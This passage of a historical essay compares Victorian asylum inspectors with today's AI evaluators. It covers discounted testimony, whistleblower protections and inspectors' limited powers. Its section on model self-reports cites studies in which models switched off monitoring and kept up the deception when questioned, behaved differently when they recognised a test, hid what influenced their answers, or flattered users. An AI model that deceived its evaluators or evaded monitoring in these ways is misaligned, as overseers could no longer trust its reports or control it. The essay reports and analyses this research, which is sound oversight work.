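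The history of asylums suggests two partial substitutes, one of which is comparison. The Metropolitan Commissioners made the survey of 1844, the harshest account of English asylums that any of the inspectorates produced, before any county superintendent had joined them. They learned what was avoidable by visiting many asylums and seeing that some managed without what others called necessary. AISI has tested dozens of models, so its researchers can compare competing companies' products, which hardly anyone inside a single lab gets to do.

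The other substitute is training inspectors in the inspectorate's own office, as the Commission did with its secretaries. This can produce experts with no obligations to the industry. But it takes years, and it works only if their knowledge stays current in that time. Cleaton left Rainhill in 1858 and was still inspecting asylums in 1893. Asylums changed so slowly that much of what he had learned there probably remained useful. Knowledge gained at a frontier lab can be out of date within a year or two, and the newest methods are often secret. An AI evaluator therefore needs a steady supply of people who have left the labs recently, and those people will know that their skills lose value the longer they stay in government.

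## Whose testimony did asylum inspectors discount, and whose can AI evaluators hear?

A Commissioner who visited an asylum once a year could learn about the other days only from people who had been there. The staff had reasons to say that all was well. Patients often said otherwise, but they had been certified insane, and inspectors seldom acted on their word alone. People at AI labs also see what happens between an evaluator's tests. Evaluators don't have a diagnosis of insanity as a reason to doubt them, but these people may have signed contracts that discourage them from talking.

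### Why a patient's complaint carried little weight

To confine a patient, two doctors (or one, for a pauper) certified in writing that his mind was unsound. The certificate also gave anyone who heard him complain an official reason to doubt him. A sane man who insisted he was sane sounded much like a deluded one, and if he lost his temper, a doctor could record that as a symptom.

In 1848 a committee of lawyers, the Society for Promoting the Amendment of the Law, pointed out that many people could gain from a confinement. Relatives might want the patient's property, and they chose the doctors who signed the certificates and paid the people who took the patient away. The committee cited one person who was wrongly confined for ten months before an appeal succeeded. It wanted someone with judicial authority to review each case soon after admission.

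Forbes Winslow, who owned an asylum in Hammersmith, replied in the *Morning Chronicle*. (His son was the L. S. F. Winslow whom Commissioner Frere later asked for a book.) Winslow had treated hundreds of insane patients over ten years and wrote that he had "never seen a person consigned to an asylum unjustly". He doubted that a judge or a small jury could detect the "delicate shades of disturbed mind". His journal reprinted the exchange in *Medical Intelligence and News* (1849).

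Winslow's experience shows how rarely he disagreed with a certificate, which is weaker evidence than he supposed. His patients were best placed to tell him he was wrong, but he had medical grounds for not believing them. He also earned his living from their fees. Isaac Ray, an American asylum doctor with a similar view, called the confinement of sane people one of the "bugbears" of the age, as *Wrongful confinement* records.

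### Private interviews and unopened letters

The Act of 1845 let the Commissioners in Lunacy decide whether to see patients in private. In licensed houses, according to Mellett, they were in theory willing to interview "suitable" patients in private and the more querulous in public. The patients with the most complaints were therefore the most likely to have to make them in front of other people. John Bucknill, who edited the asylum doctors' journal, saw a different fault, which was that quiet convalescents were the patients most likely to benefit from leaving but the least likely to ask for an interview.

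Patients could also write letters, but the asylum handled the post. In the early 1850s William Conolly, who ran Hayes Park asylum near London, several times held back letters to and from a patient named Captain Childe. The Commissioners went along with Conolly's efforts to keep Childe's supporters away. The parliamentary committee that examined the lunacy laws in 1859 and 1860 proposed that patients normally be free to write and receive visits, with an appeal to the inspectors if the asylum refused. *The Parliamentary Inquiry Concerning Lunatics* (1860) reprints the committee's recommendations.

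Parliament accepted part of this. The amending Act of 1862 required asylums to forward, unopened, any letter a private patient addressed to the Commissioners. A superintendent could stop a letter to anyone else, but he had to mark it as stopped and show it to the Commissioners or visitors when they next came. The *Lunacy Act, 1890* extended the protection to all patients and to letters addressed to other officials, including the Lord Chancellor and the Home Secretary. A manager who failed to forward a protected letter could be fined up to £20. The Commissioners could also order asylums to put up notices telling private patients of their right to send these letters and to ask for a private interview.

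These rules protected a letter only after the patient had handed it over. He still needed paper, and he had to give the letter to an attendant, who might be the person it was about. Reformers had suggested sealed post boxes in asylums, but doctors disliked the idea because it reduced their control.

### The Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society

The reformers who proposed post boxes included several former patients. Richard Paternoster, a former clerk in the Madras civil service, left a Kensington madhouse in 1838 after 41 days. He had been confined after a quarrel with his father over money, and the Metropolitan Commissioners had voted only six to four to release him. He advertised in *The Times* for fellow sufferers, and the group that gathered round him became the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society in 1845. *Advocacy or Folly* (Hervey, 1986) reconstructs the society's history from government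 files and the Commission's minutes.

The Society's best-known member was John Perceval, a son of the former prime minister Spencer Perceval. He became psychotic in 1831, and his family placed him first at Brislington House near Bristol and then at Ticehurst in Sussex, two of the most respected private asylums in the country. He never claimed that he had been sane, but he complained that nobody at Brislington House would discuss his treatment with him and that the doctor punished his objections with solitary confinement, a strait-jacket or a cold bath. After his discharge in 1834, he published two volumes about his treatment.

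People often confused whether a patient had been ill with whether he was telling the truth. Perceval had been ill, and he may also have been telling the truth about the cold baths. Hervey thinks the illness does not invalidate the criticism, but many of Perceval's contemporaries disagreed. Perceval also embarrassed his own class by describing in print how gentlemen fared in asylums. Shaftesbury, who had been at Harrow with him, was reluctant to acknowledge him in public afterwards.

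The Society probably never had more than sixty members, but they included ten lawyers and several MPs. In 1845 one of the MPs, Thomas Duncombe, threatened to delay Shaftesbury's bill and won several changes to it. One required doctors to write on the certificate the facts that had led them to think a patient insane. Another let abused or neglected patients get a copy of the papers used to confine them. Both changes gave outsiders written evidence to check besides the patient's word.

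Hervey counts at least seventy patients whom the Society had tried to help by 1863. Asylum owners often refused its representatives entry, so it had to turn to the Commissioners, who were slow to help and refused it copies of certificates on minor technicalities. In 1857 the Society complained of cruelty at Fisherton House in Salisbury, and the Commissioners said they were satisfied with the "unqualified denial" of its proprietor, Dr Finch. A year later the Commissioners criticised Finch for using a "ducking bath" and leaving his patients mostly to attendants.

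The Commissioners could be careless with their informants too. They normally kept an informant's name secret, but in 1858 they gave away the name of Admiral Saumarez of the Society after he reported an unregistered patient in Hampshire. A month later he reported that a patient at the Surrey county asylum had died of mistreatment. Ten days passed before a Commissioner consulted Shaftesbury, who decided to do nothing unless the Home Secretary wrote to the Commissioners about the death.

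An admiral risked little by complaining, but William Cole, a former patient of Fisherton House, told Perceval he had been afraid to speak at a meeting Shaftesbury chaired, in case someone used his words "to shut him up again". His fear was reasonable, because he had already been seized once outside the Commissioners' office.

The Society also damaged its own credibility. Its solicitor, Gilbert Bolden, at first judged Captain Childe sane, although Childe had been confined for believing that Queen Victoria was in love with him. In 1848 two patients, Dixon and Pulverstoft, complained that the Society, which existed to make others listen to patients, was acting for them without their consent, and a court found Dixon insane. These mistakes gave the Commissioners reason to doubt the Society's later complaints, including the valid ones.

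The Society did best when it turned complaints into claims that others could verify. It prompted a Gloucestershire magistrate named Purnell to hold a detailed inquiry in 1848 into Fishponds asylum in Bristol, which had an excellent reputation. He found neglect, cruelty and more than fifty faulty certificates. The following year another magistrate took Perceval along on an official visit to a neighbouring asylum, where they questioned patients together. The Commissioners reported this to the Home Secretary as a bad precedent. They could have seen it as a way to learn more from visits, since a former patient might know what to ask.

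### The inquiry of 1859 and 1860

A petition by one of the Society's allies led the House of Commons to set up a committee on the lunacy laws in 1859. Perceval gave evidence to it as the Society's secretary. He told the MPs that inspectors' visits were often "worse than nothing", because they encouraged patients to complain and the asylum then took revenge. He also said attendants in refractory wards, where asylums put their most difficult patients, commonly threw patients onto stone floors, knelt on their chests and seized them by the throat.

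*The Parliamentary Inquiry and Popular Notions Concerning the Treatment of Lunatics* (1860), a review in Winslow's journal, called this evidence "nothing but baseless suspicion", left it "to the contempt of our readers", and quoted Perceval's proposals at length to amuse them. Nine years earlier, *An Appeal from Bethlehem* (1851), in the same journal, had called Perceval "a kind and benevolent man" and agreed with some of his criticism of the barred windows and bare walls at Bethlem. Any visitor could see the windows, but the claims dismissed in 1860 were about what attendants did when no visitor was there.

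Some of the reviewer's criticism was fair. When an MP asked Perceval whether he had grounds for calling this violence the normal treatment, he answered that he suspected it was. He had also reasoned that if a bad law caused the cruelty in one asylum, other asylums under the same law were probably cruel too. That is a good reason to inspect other asylums, but it can't establish that violence was normal everywhere. The reviewer's scorn wasn't limited to former patients. He classed Shaftesbury with Perceval because Shaftesbury had attacked private asylums in general terms without naming cases.

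The Commissioners' evidence was nevertheless closer to Perceval's than the reviewer allowed. Shaftesbury had told the committee in its first session that proprietors could and often did "cook" their case-books, and that bad practices resumed "when we turn our backs" (*Proposed Legislation in Lunacy*, 1859). Another Commissioner, W. G. Campbell, said that attendants did use violence on patients and that several months rarely passed without a case. The MPs asked him for figures. He had trouble finding any, because the Commissioners kept no register of the acts of cruelty they investigated on their visits. He eventually produced a count of attendants whom asylums had dismissed for striking or ill-using patients over about twelve years:

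| Type of asylum | Men dismissed | Women dismissed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| County asylums | 49 | 25 | 74 |
| Licensed houses | 48 | 20 | 68 |

The reviewer treated these numbers as small, but they are a minimum because they include only cases that an asylum's managers accepted as proved and reported. Campbell thought the managers made all these dismissals without prompting from the Commissioners. If so, the figures show how often managers believed a complaint, and we can learn little from them about how often inspectors uncovered violence themselves.

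Campbell also described how an inspector usually handled a complaint. A patient would tell him that a nurse had been rough and that the superintendent had not believed it. Campbell would ask the nurse, and "as a matter of course, she has said that it was not true". The complaint went no further, because it was one person's word against another's and one of the two was certified insane.

In July 1858, however, Campbell believed a patient who said he had seen an attendant at a county asylum hit two other patients with a rope. The attendant said it was a little piece of string from a bedstead, and the superintendent vouched for his staff. Campbell and his colleague questioned everyone on the spot and decided that the patient was right. The asylum dismissed two attendants. It probably helped that the witness was not complaining about his own treatment and that there was a physical object to argue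 about.

The committee concluded in 1860 that cases of unjustified confinement were "extremely rare". It knew of one in the past year, that of a man whose supposed delusion turned out not to be one. The Commissioners had him released as soon as they visited, but by then he had been confined for six weeks. Historians broadly support the committee on this point. Hervey cites McCandless's finding that most doubtful confinements came from ignorance, incompetence or carelessness, and that few were plots against sane people. But the Society had never claimed that such plots were common. Most of its work concerned people who were ill but were badly treated or did not need to be in an asylum, and the committee's finding about sane people did not address those complaints.

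### Louisa Lowe, Manchester and the inquiry of 1877

The Society faded in the 1860s as its leading members died. In 1873 Louisa Lowe founded the Lunacy Law Reform Association. She had left her husband, a vicar, and he had put her in an asylum because of her spiritualism, the belief that the dead communicate with the living. She said he wanted her property. Spiritualism had many respectable followers in the 1870s, so her case depended on whether an unusual belief was an illness.

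Lowe attacked the Commissioners more fiercely than Perceval had. She accused several of them by name, and a New York newspaper summarized her charge as running "a profitable trade" with asylum owners. Neither the Commission nor any of its members replied. Mellett finds grounds to suspect them of laxity, but not of corruption. By Lowe's account, a woman asked in 1880 to be released from a private asylum where her brother had put her, apparently for money. Lowe says the Commission's secretary, John Perceval's nephew Charles, told the woman that the Commission would not intervene because her brother could remove her whenever he wished.

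The Manchester case of 1873 was more serious. Mellett finds that Commissioner Cleaton reported dishonestly on the unlawful committal of a sane woman. An inspector's report should have been her best protection, since an official finding would carry weight that her own protests did not. The pamphlet about the case accused two Commissioners, and its title attributes the charges to "a magistrate and others"; a magistrate could get a hearing that she could not. The case also came up in four questions at the parliamentary inquiry of 1877. Mellett gives his verdict in a single sentence, so exactly what Cleaton did remains unclear.

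A new Commons committee took evidence on the lunacy laws in 1877. Clouston, who ran the Royal Asylum in Edinburgh, wrote in 1894 that the committee had let everyone with a grievance appear and had concluded that it received "no effective evidence of the detention of really sane persons as lunatics". He called the people behind the agitation "cranks" and "half-cured lunatics let out of asylums".

Clouston's summary does not specify what would have counted as effective evidence. A former patient's account was open to the objection that he had been insane at the time, and the certificates and case-books came from the people he was accusing. A doctor who had examined him independently would have been a good witness, but the asylum decided whether to let one in. Complaints may have failed because they were untrue or because the complainants could not get evidence to support them, and the committee's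 conclusion is consistent with either explanation.

### What an inspector could reasonably believe

The Commissioners had reasons other than prejudice to doubt what patients said. Some complaints were delusions, and some patients who seemed rational were in danger. In his letters of 1848, Winslow described a hypothetical man who has tried to kill himself and then talks calmly and sensibly to a jury. The jury sets him free, and within an hour he is dead. The example suited Winslow's argument, but doctors did meet patients like this. An inspector who trusted his own impression could therefore go wrong in either direction.

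James Wilkes told the committee of 1877 that Commissioners could not judge a person's sanity just by talking to him. Mellett remarks that talking was the only contact they had with patients. Many patients saw an inspector for a few minutes a year, which was too short to settle a doubtful diagnosis.

But an inspector did not have to settle the diagnosis to deal with a complaint about a beating. The courts had reached this view by 1851, when the Commissioners prosecuted an asylum attendant named Samuel Hill over a patient's death. The main witness, Richard Donelly, was another patient who believed that spirits talked to him. Lord Campbell, the Lord Chief Justice, accepted his evidence. He said a witness could testify if he understood what he was saying and "the obligation of an oath", and the jury would then decide how much to believe. The Commissioners had argued for this, and the Alleged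 Lunatics' Friend Society praised them for it.

Campbell's inquiry into the rope worked in the same way. He asked whether the alleged event had happened, not whether the patient was well, and looked for other evidence. An inspector could do this for any complaint that named a person, a place or an object. This took time the Commissioners lacked, and it worked much less well when a patient said only that the staff were cruel.

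### Lab employees as witnesses

Employees are a lab's closest equivalent to the patient who knew what happened between visits. They see the failed tests, the warnings that managers overruled, and the unannounced models. They make better witnesses than patients in most respects, because they understand what they see, keep records, and can leave. Commissioners could interview patients in private, but AISI and CAISI have no right to interview a lab's staff.

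A lab can discourage its staff from talking in several ways. The work is confidential, and much of an employee's pay may be in shares. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox in May 2024 (*ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*) that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Staff who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and the agreement barred anyone who signed from mentioning that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. OpenAI then apologised and released former staff from the promise. But until a former employee spoke to a journalist, an outside evaluator could not have known why former staff were so quiet.

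The next month, thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them much, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts and many of the risks that worried them involved nothing illegal.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, partly answers this. It bars frontier developers from punishing covered employees who report a breach of the Act or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, and from using contracts to prevent such reports. The danger need not be illegal, but the Act counts a risk as catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than fifty people, or do over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also run an anonymous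 internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it.

The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across something alarming has to rely on California's general law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. The Act protects reports to the state's attorney general, to a federal authority, or to certain people inside the company. CAISI is part of a federal department, so reports to it are probably protected. The Act does not cover reports to journalists or to AISI, which belongs to a foreign government.

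Suppose a safety researcher knows that her company gave AISI a version of a model that was more likely to pass its tests. She would have to argue that this created a catastrophic danger or broke the Act, for instance because it made the company's public statements about such dangers misleading. She might be right, but she would be risking her career on an argument that no court has tested.

EU law covers more people. A 2019 directive protects workers, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act from 2 August 2026. An employer that punishes someone after a report has to prove that it had another reason, and no contract can waive these rights. The AI Office opened a confidential channel for such reports in November 2025. But most employees of the leading American labs work in the United States, where they would find it hard to enforce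 a European right. The directive also concerns breaches of law, so it has the limit criticized in the 2024 letter, though the AI Act has created legal duties covering some of those risks.

Several AI lab employees spoke out in 2026 by resigning. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to *AISN #81* (2026), a Center for AI Safety newsletter. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left the company and called its culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to, according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026) from Digital Market Reports.

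People listened to them far more readily than to Perceval, and nobody could dismiss Robinson as ignorant of how OpenAI assessed safety. But an evaluator can't do much with the statement that a culture is broken. She needs to know which test, model and decision are involved, and a confidentiality agreement covers those details. An employee who keeps to the agreement can make only general statements, which the company can call unfounded. Perceval was in much the same position when a reviewer mocked him for lack of proof after the Commissioners had refused his Society the documents. Laws that let employees give details to an official in confidence are therefore more useful to an evaluator than a right to complain in public.

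Someone who has resigned also can't tell evaluators what the lab did last week. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (October 2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to leave. His advice may be right for other reasons, but if many people follow it, fewer people inside the labs will be inclined to tell evaluators anything.

### Users and outside researchers

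Users see a model in ordinary use, on a scale no test can match. They can also save what it wrote, so no one has to rely on their memory. Their reports contain little evidence of why a model misbehaved, and many are mistaken because people misread answers or leave out the instructions they gave the model.

A company can discount testimony even from people whose sanity it doesn't doubt, as OpenAI did in April 2025. On 25 April it released an update to its GPT-4o model that made ChatGPT flatter people and endorse bad ideas. Users noticed at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) the company explained that some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. They had noticed a real problem but could not yet quantify it, and OpenAI had no test for flattery. The company gave more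 weight to the good results from its automated tests and a trial with a small group of users, and went ahead with the release.

An evaluator that measures only what it thought of in advance could make the same mistake. User complaints are an easy source of other things to measure, but they go to the lab, so an evaluator sees only those that people post in public or that the lab passes on.

Independent researchers can investigate such reports systematically, if the lab lets them. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), point out that companies' terms of use often forbid things safety researchers have to try, such as getting round a safeguard. A company can close the account of someone who does this in good faith. Some companies run access programmes for researchers, but they choose who takes part. Longpre and colleagues propose that companies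 promise not to sue or suspend people who follow agreed rules. Without such a promise, outside researchers are a little like the Alleged Lunatics' Friend Society, which could not see a patient unless somebody let it in, although researchers can at least use any model on sale to the public.

### What models report about themselves

An evaluator can also question the model, which is kept inside the lab as a patient was kept inside an asylum, but the two differ as witnesses. A patient who reported a beating had been there when it happened and usually wanted somebody to stop it. A model often has no record of its earlier work, and what it writes about its own training may come from general text about AI. The lab has also trained it to talk about itself in a certain way, whereas a keeper could frighten a patient into silence but could not choose what the patient would sincerely say.

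Models have some information about themselves that outsiders lack. In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained Llama 70B to predict its own responses to simple prompts. They also trained GPT-4o, a stronger model, to predict Llama's responses from records of its behaviour. Llama was right 48.5 percent of the time, and GPT-4o was right 31.8 percent. The advantage disappeared on more complicated tasks. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted the pattern of activity for a concept into a running model and asked whether it detected anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept in about 20 percent of trials.

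Models are less dependable about why they gave an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints to test questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 percent of the time. Someone who relied on the reasoning would usually have missed the hint's influence.

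Questioning a model about its misconduct can also fail. Meinke, Schoen and colleagues, in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (2024), gave models tasks in which they could secretly act against their instructions, for instance by switching off a monitoring system. After OpenAI's o1 did so, it kept up the deception in more than 85 percent of its answers to follow-up questions.

Training can improve on this. Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI, in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), had a version of GPT-5 write a separate report on its own conduct after each answer, and rewarded the report only for honesty. In tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and then failed to admit it in 4.4 percent of cases on average. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misconduct it concealed was higher. The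 result also shows how much a model's candour depends on the lab that trains it, which could presumably train it not to confess.

The labs have since replaced all the models used in these experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to current models. The experiments do show that reliability varies a great deal with the question. An evaluator would have to measure it for each model and each kind of statement she wanted to rely on.

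A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Needham, Edkins and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), showed models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would pick out the test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for the human judges. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), reduced the rate of covert rule-breaking by OpenAI's o3 from 13 percent to 0.4 percent by training the model to avoid it. But they also found that o3 broke fewer rules when it believed it was being tested, so part of the improvement may not carry over to ordinary use.

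This is like the licensed house where word came that the Commissioners had got off the train, except that here the warning reaches the model itself. It also makes a model's stated principles a weak guide to how it acts. When AISI replayed its July incident, the model often said, in answer to a separate question, that the attack would be harmful, but it still attacked.

Evaluators can use the approach that worked for Campbell and the rope. If a model reports that it deleted a file or copied an answer, they can check the logs. Such an admission is a useful lead even from an unreliable source. A denial is much less useful, because a model would deny wrongdoing whether it was innocent or hiding something. Repeating the question may not help, because a model that has learned a false answer may give it every time.

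Whether a model has interests of its own is a separate question. In *Exploring model welfare* (2025), Anthropic wrote that it was deeply uncertain whether models could have experiences that matter morally. In *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023), Perez and Long suggest training models to answer questions about themselves that researchers can check, then seeing whether the accuracy carries over to questions they can't check, such as whether a model suffers. An evaluator investigating a deleted file can leave open whether the model has interests, because the log is the same either way.

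## What happens when inspectors find fault?

An inspector who had seen a bad ward, or who believed a patient's complaint, still had to get somebody to fix the problem. The College's commissioners could only report to a body with no power to punish. The Commissioners in Lunacy had more power, but outside London they usually had to persuade somebody else to act.

| Where the fault was | Who could correct it | What the Commissioners could do |
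|---|---|---|
| Licensed house in London | The Commissioners | Refuse to renew the licence |
| Licensed house elsewhere | County magistrates, who granted the licences | Urge the magistrates not to renew |
| County asylum | The county's committee of magistrates, sometimes under pressure from the Home Secretary | Report and advise |
| Workhouse | The local guardians, under a central poor-law authority | Write a recommendation in the visiting book |

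AISI and CAISI cannot refuse a lab a licence, because neither Britain nor the United States requires one to release a model. Their position is closest to that of a Commissioner inspecting a workhouse.

### Licences outside London

The Commissioners sent applicants for a licence a questionnaire about their qualifications, experience, character and finances. In their first year only one house lost its licence, Gate Helmesley Retreat near York. Since it was outside London, the Commissioners presumably had the support of the magistrates or a minister. Mellett finds it unbelievable that no other house lost its licence that year. The survey of 1844 had condemned eleven asylums almost without qualification, although some may have closed or improved in the meantime.

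In 1850 the Commissioners complained that Belle Vue House, a private asylum at Devizes in Wiltshire, had been continually defective, and they urged the magistrates not to renew its licence. The chairman of quarter sessions, the court at which the county's magistrates met, did not answer their letter. The magistrates licensed the house in two consecutive years. The Commissioners made this public in their annual reports, but the house stayed open.

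In 1863, after an attendant at Lancaster used undue force and a patient died, the Commissioners could not get the magistrates to do more than mildly reprimand the attendant.

The Commissioners could not easily criticise magistrates for licensing a bad house, because they relied on magistrates for their everyday work. Magistrates visited provincial asylums more often than the Commissioners did, and the Commissioners wrote that they could not have administered the lunacy laws efficiently without this help.

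The Commissioners had more success in getting patients released, where the Act of 1845 gave them some power of their own. They first suggested release to a friend of the patient or to the parish officers, and used their own power only if refused, which was rare. In the provinces they wrote their advice in a book kept for the purpose, and they claimed that visiting magistrates invariably followed it. People may have taken the advice because they knew the Commissioners could act without them. But magistrates also had little to lose by releasing a patient, whereas closing a house could ruin a neighbour.

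### Why the Commissioners hesitated

The Commissioners themselves also held back for fear of ruining someone. James Wilkes told the parliamentary committee of 1859 that it was extremely difficult to refuse to renew a licence, because a general policy of refusal would mean "reducing many families to absolute beggary". He said a Commissioner would shrug and say, "What a sad place this is," but could not bring himself to take away the livelihood of someone who had committed no offence. He admitted that the Commissioners had "erred upon the side of lenity", and said they had tried persuasion year after year until he lost all patience.

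Wilkes had a point about fairness, since many of these proprietors had broken no law and losing a licence was a severe penalty for running a dismal house. But he was weighing that penalty against harm to the patients, which he could see less clearly. A Commissioner met the proprietor and could easily imagine the family's future, whereas the patients had been living in the house before he came and would go on living there after he left. He also had to consider where the patients would go if the house closed, because asylums were scarce in the 1840s and many were overcrowded.

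The Commissioners might have punished more houses if they could have imposed a smaller penalty. Refusing a licence was so drastic that a proprietor who obeyed the law and responded politely to suggestions could run a house badly for years with little fear of it. The export controls that the American government used against Anthropic in June 2026 were similarly blunt.

### Recommendations to workhouses

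Between 1857 and 1859 the Commissioners visited all 655 workhouses in England and Wales. When a Commissioner thought an inmate belonged in an asylum, he wrote this in the visiting book and told the workhouse master to show the entry to the guardians, who had to pay for asylum care. If the guardians did nothing, the Commissioners could appeal to the central poor-law authority, which offered to help. The Commissioners reported in 1859 that the authority's efforts had failed and that the guardians had continued to neglect their suggestions. They wrote that their task was to detect an evil that "we have not the power to remove".

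In 1862 Parliament gave the Commissioners a new rule to enforce. Relieving officers, who dealt with poor people's requests for help, had to report any pauper they knew to be insane to a magistrate within three days. Many officers ignored the rule and took insane paupers straight to the workhouse, although they could be fined for it. The Commissioners said they would always prosecute wilful neglect, but they seldom did, partly because convictions were technically hard to get. They also thought that convicting an officer would achieve little when he had acted under pressure from the guardians who employed him. They needed power over the guardians, which the Act had not given them.

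By the 1870s, 104 of the country's 688 workhouses had built separate wards for insane inmates. The Commissioners complained that these wards led to "a direct violation of the lunacy laws", because guardians used them to avoid paying for an asylum. Yet the Commissioners visited the wards as often as they visited county asylums. This was sensible for the patients' sake, but Mellett points out that it tacitly recognised the wards as asylums.

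Because the Commissioners lacked power, they also asked for less. They would have liked every curable patient to go to an asylum, but in 1857 they accepted the local officials' view that "harmless" cases could stay in the workhouse, although medical opinion was against this. Eventually, in Mellett's view, they could realistically hope only to influence which kinds of patient stayed. This could happen without any workhouse master winning them over. An inspector who is refused often enough may start to ask only for what he expects to get, and his reports will then make conditions look closer to the standard than they are.

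The guardians had a better reason to change from 1874, when the government began paying a grant of four shillings a week towards each pauper in an asylum. When asylum care cost about eight shillings a week and the workhouse three, a grant of this size would have cut the extra cost of an asylum from five shillings to one.

### What the published reports left out

The Metropolitan Commissioners' published reports averaged about six pages, including the statistics. In their first year they licensed 38 private asylums. They wrote that between 1832 and 1836 they had "attended every reasonable request made by patients" and had found some remedy for every evil "whenever a remedy has been practicable".

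These sentences could be true of badly run asylums. The Commissioners decided which requests were reasonable and which remedies were practicable, so a reader could not tell how many complaints they had rejected or how many faults they had left alone. They did not record a flagrant breach of the law until the end of 1837, and then they failed to get it corrected. They also had an interest in reporting favourably, because a harsh report on a house would have raised the question of why they kept renewing its licence.

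The Quail case of 1845 and 1846 is a clearer example of a misleading report. In their annual report, the Commissioners hid the year in which they had failed to check on Quail and presented their later pursuit of him as a success. Mellett calls this account disingenuous and blames the failure on the idleness of the Commission's secretary, Robert Lutwidge, to whom Quail had first presented himself.

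A member of Parliament who read the report would have thought that alert inspectors had caught an offender. The report gave that impression by leaving out a single fact, the date on which Quail first spoke to the office. Mellett could discover the omission because the Commission's internal papers had survived and he compared them with what it published. But he cites the case as a sign of laxity, and one case can't show how often the Commissioners' reports misled people.

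### The complaint that inspectors had too much power

Some doctors thought the Commissioners far too powerful. In 1866 the *British and Foreign Medico-Chirurgical Review*, a medical journal, attacked the whole system of central inspection. It accepted that a public outcry over real cruelty had created the Commission, but argued that the cruelty had passed and a "central despotism" was no longer needed. It complained that the Commissioners had kept trying to add to their powers, and that the recent Acts had all helped them to crush some opposition or meddle in somebody's business. Even conscientious private proprietors, it said, had to give way in self-defence.

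The writer also said that the country gentlemen who managed public asylums often knew how little they understood, and so accepted the Commissioners' suggestions. If they refused, the Commissioners could embarrass them with persistent opposition and threaten them with "the terrors of the Secretary of State".

The Commissioners seemed tyrannical to people they inspected, even though they could not get an answer from Wiltshire. This was partly because they had more power over some of those people than over others. A proprietor in London needed their licence to stay in business, while a magistrate or a guardian needed nothing from them. The Commissioners could also make refusal tiresome. They objected to Middlesex's plans to build near Hanwell through one Home Secretary, Sir James Graham, without result. The magistrates changed their plans only after his successor, Sir George Grey, "strongly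 recommended" it. To the Commissioners this was a long effort to get around their lack of authority, but a magistrate could easily have experienced it as bullying.

Asylum doctors were divided over central inspection. Mellett finds that doctors in public asylums mostly accepted the principle of state control, as long as it respected their medical authority, and that the strongest opposition came from the owners of private asylums. John Arlidge, a doctor who defended the Commission, thought the English disliked centralisation so much that they were hard to govern systematically.

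The critics' factual case was weak. Factory inspectors had wider discretion than the Commissioners even after Parliament reduced it in 1844, and in 1856 private proprietors had successfully resisted the demand for their fees. But the 1866 writer was right that each new Act tended to add to the Commissioners' powers, and that people who depend on an inspector's goodwill may hide their disagreement. If a house raised no objection, it could be because it was well run and had nothing to complain of, because the people running it were afraid, or because they had reached a comfortable arrangement with the inspectors.

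### How historians judge the Commission

Mellett thinks the Commissioners had influence but not formal power (in Roman terms, *auctoritas* but not *potestas*). They could persuade conscientious asylum staff and committees to follow their advice, but had to go through the Home Office or the poor-law authority to get anyone else to act. He still thinks they improved asylums by securing a minimum of record-keeping and humane treatment, which they could not do in workhouses, and by telling asylums what had worked elsewhere. Joseph Mortimer Granville, an outsider who reported on asylums for the *Lancet* in the 1870s, broadly agreed. He did not think all their recommendations wise, but he wrote of the "permanent and increasing value" of their services.

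The influence that Mellett describes worked slowly, even where the law supported the Commissioners. Parliament made county asylums compulsory in 1845, but the Commissioners put no pressure on counties without one until August 1848. Cambridge did not submit plans until 1852, after many threats.

Other historians disagree about what the Commission should have been trying to do. Kathleen Jones, in *A History of the Mental Health Services* (1972), treats the Commissioners as guardians of reform, but argues that concern with legal procedure prevailed over humane and medical progress after 1845 and betrayed the reform movement. On this view, the Commissioners spent their effort on certificates and forms while the quality of care suffered.

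In *Museums of Madness* (1979), Andrew Scull doubts that the reform was as benevolent as its supporters believed. He connects the growth of asylums with a market economy that had little place for people who could not work, and with doctors' efforts to establish themselves as the experts on insanity. Jones sees the Commission as part of a good movement that went wrong, whereas Scull's argument implies that the Commission's success in filling the country with asylums was part of the problem.

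Mellett disagrees with Jones about the law. He thinks law was a suitable way to control asylums because they took away people's liberty. He doubts that a purely medical system would have been kinder to paupers, since doctors' idea of a cure reflected the values of their own class. He is closer to Scull on results. People came to judge the system by how many places it provided instead of how many patients it cured, and by that standard the Commission did well.

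AISI has also measured its progress partly by how much it does, reporting that it tested 16 models in its first year. That figure shows that labs cooperated and that AISI's staff were busy, but not whether any model became safer.

### What happens to AISI's findings

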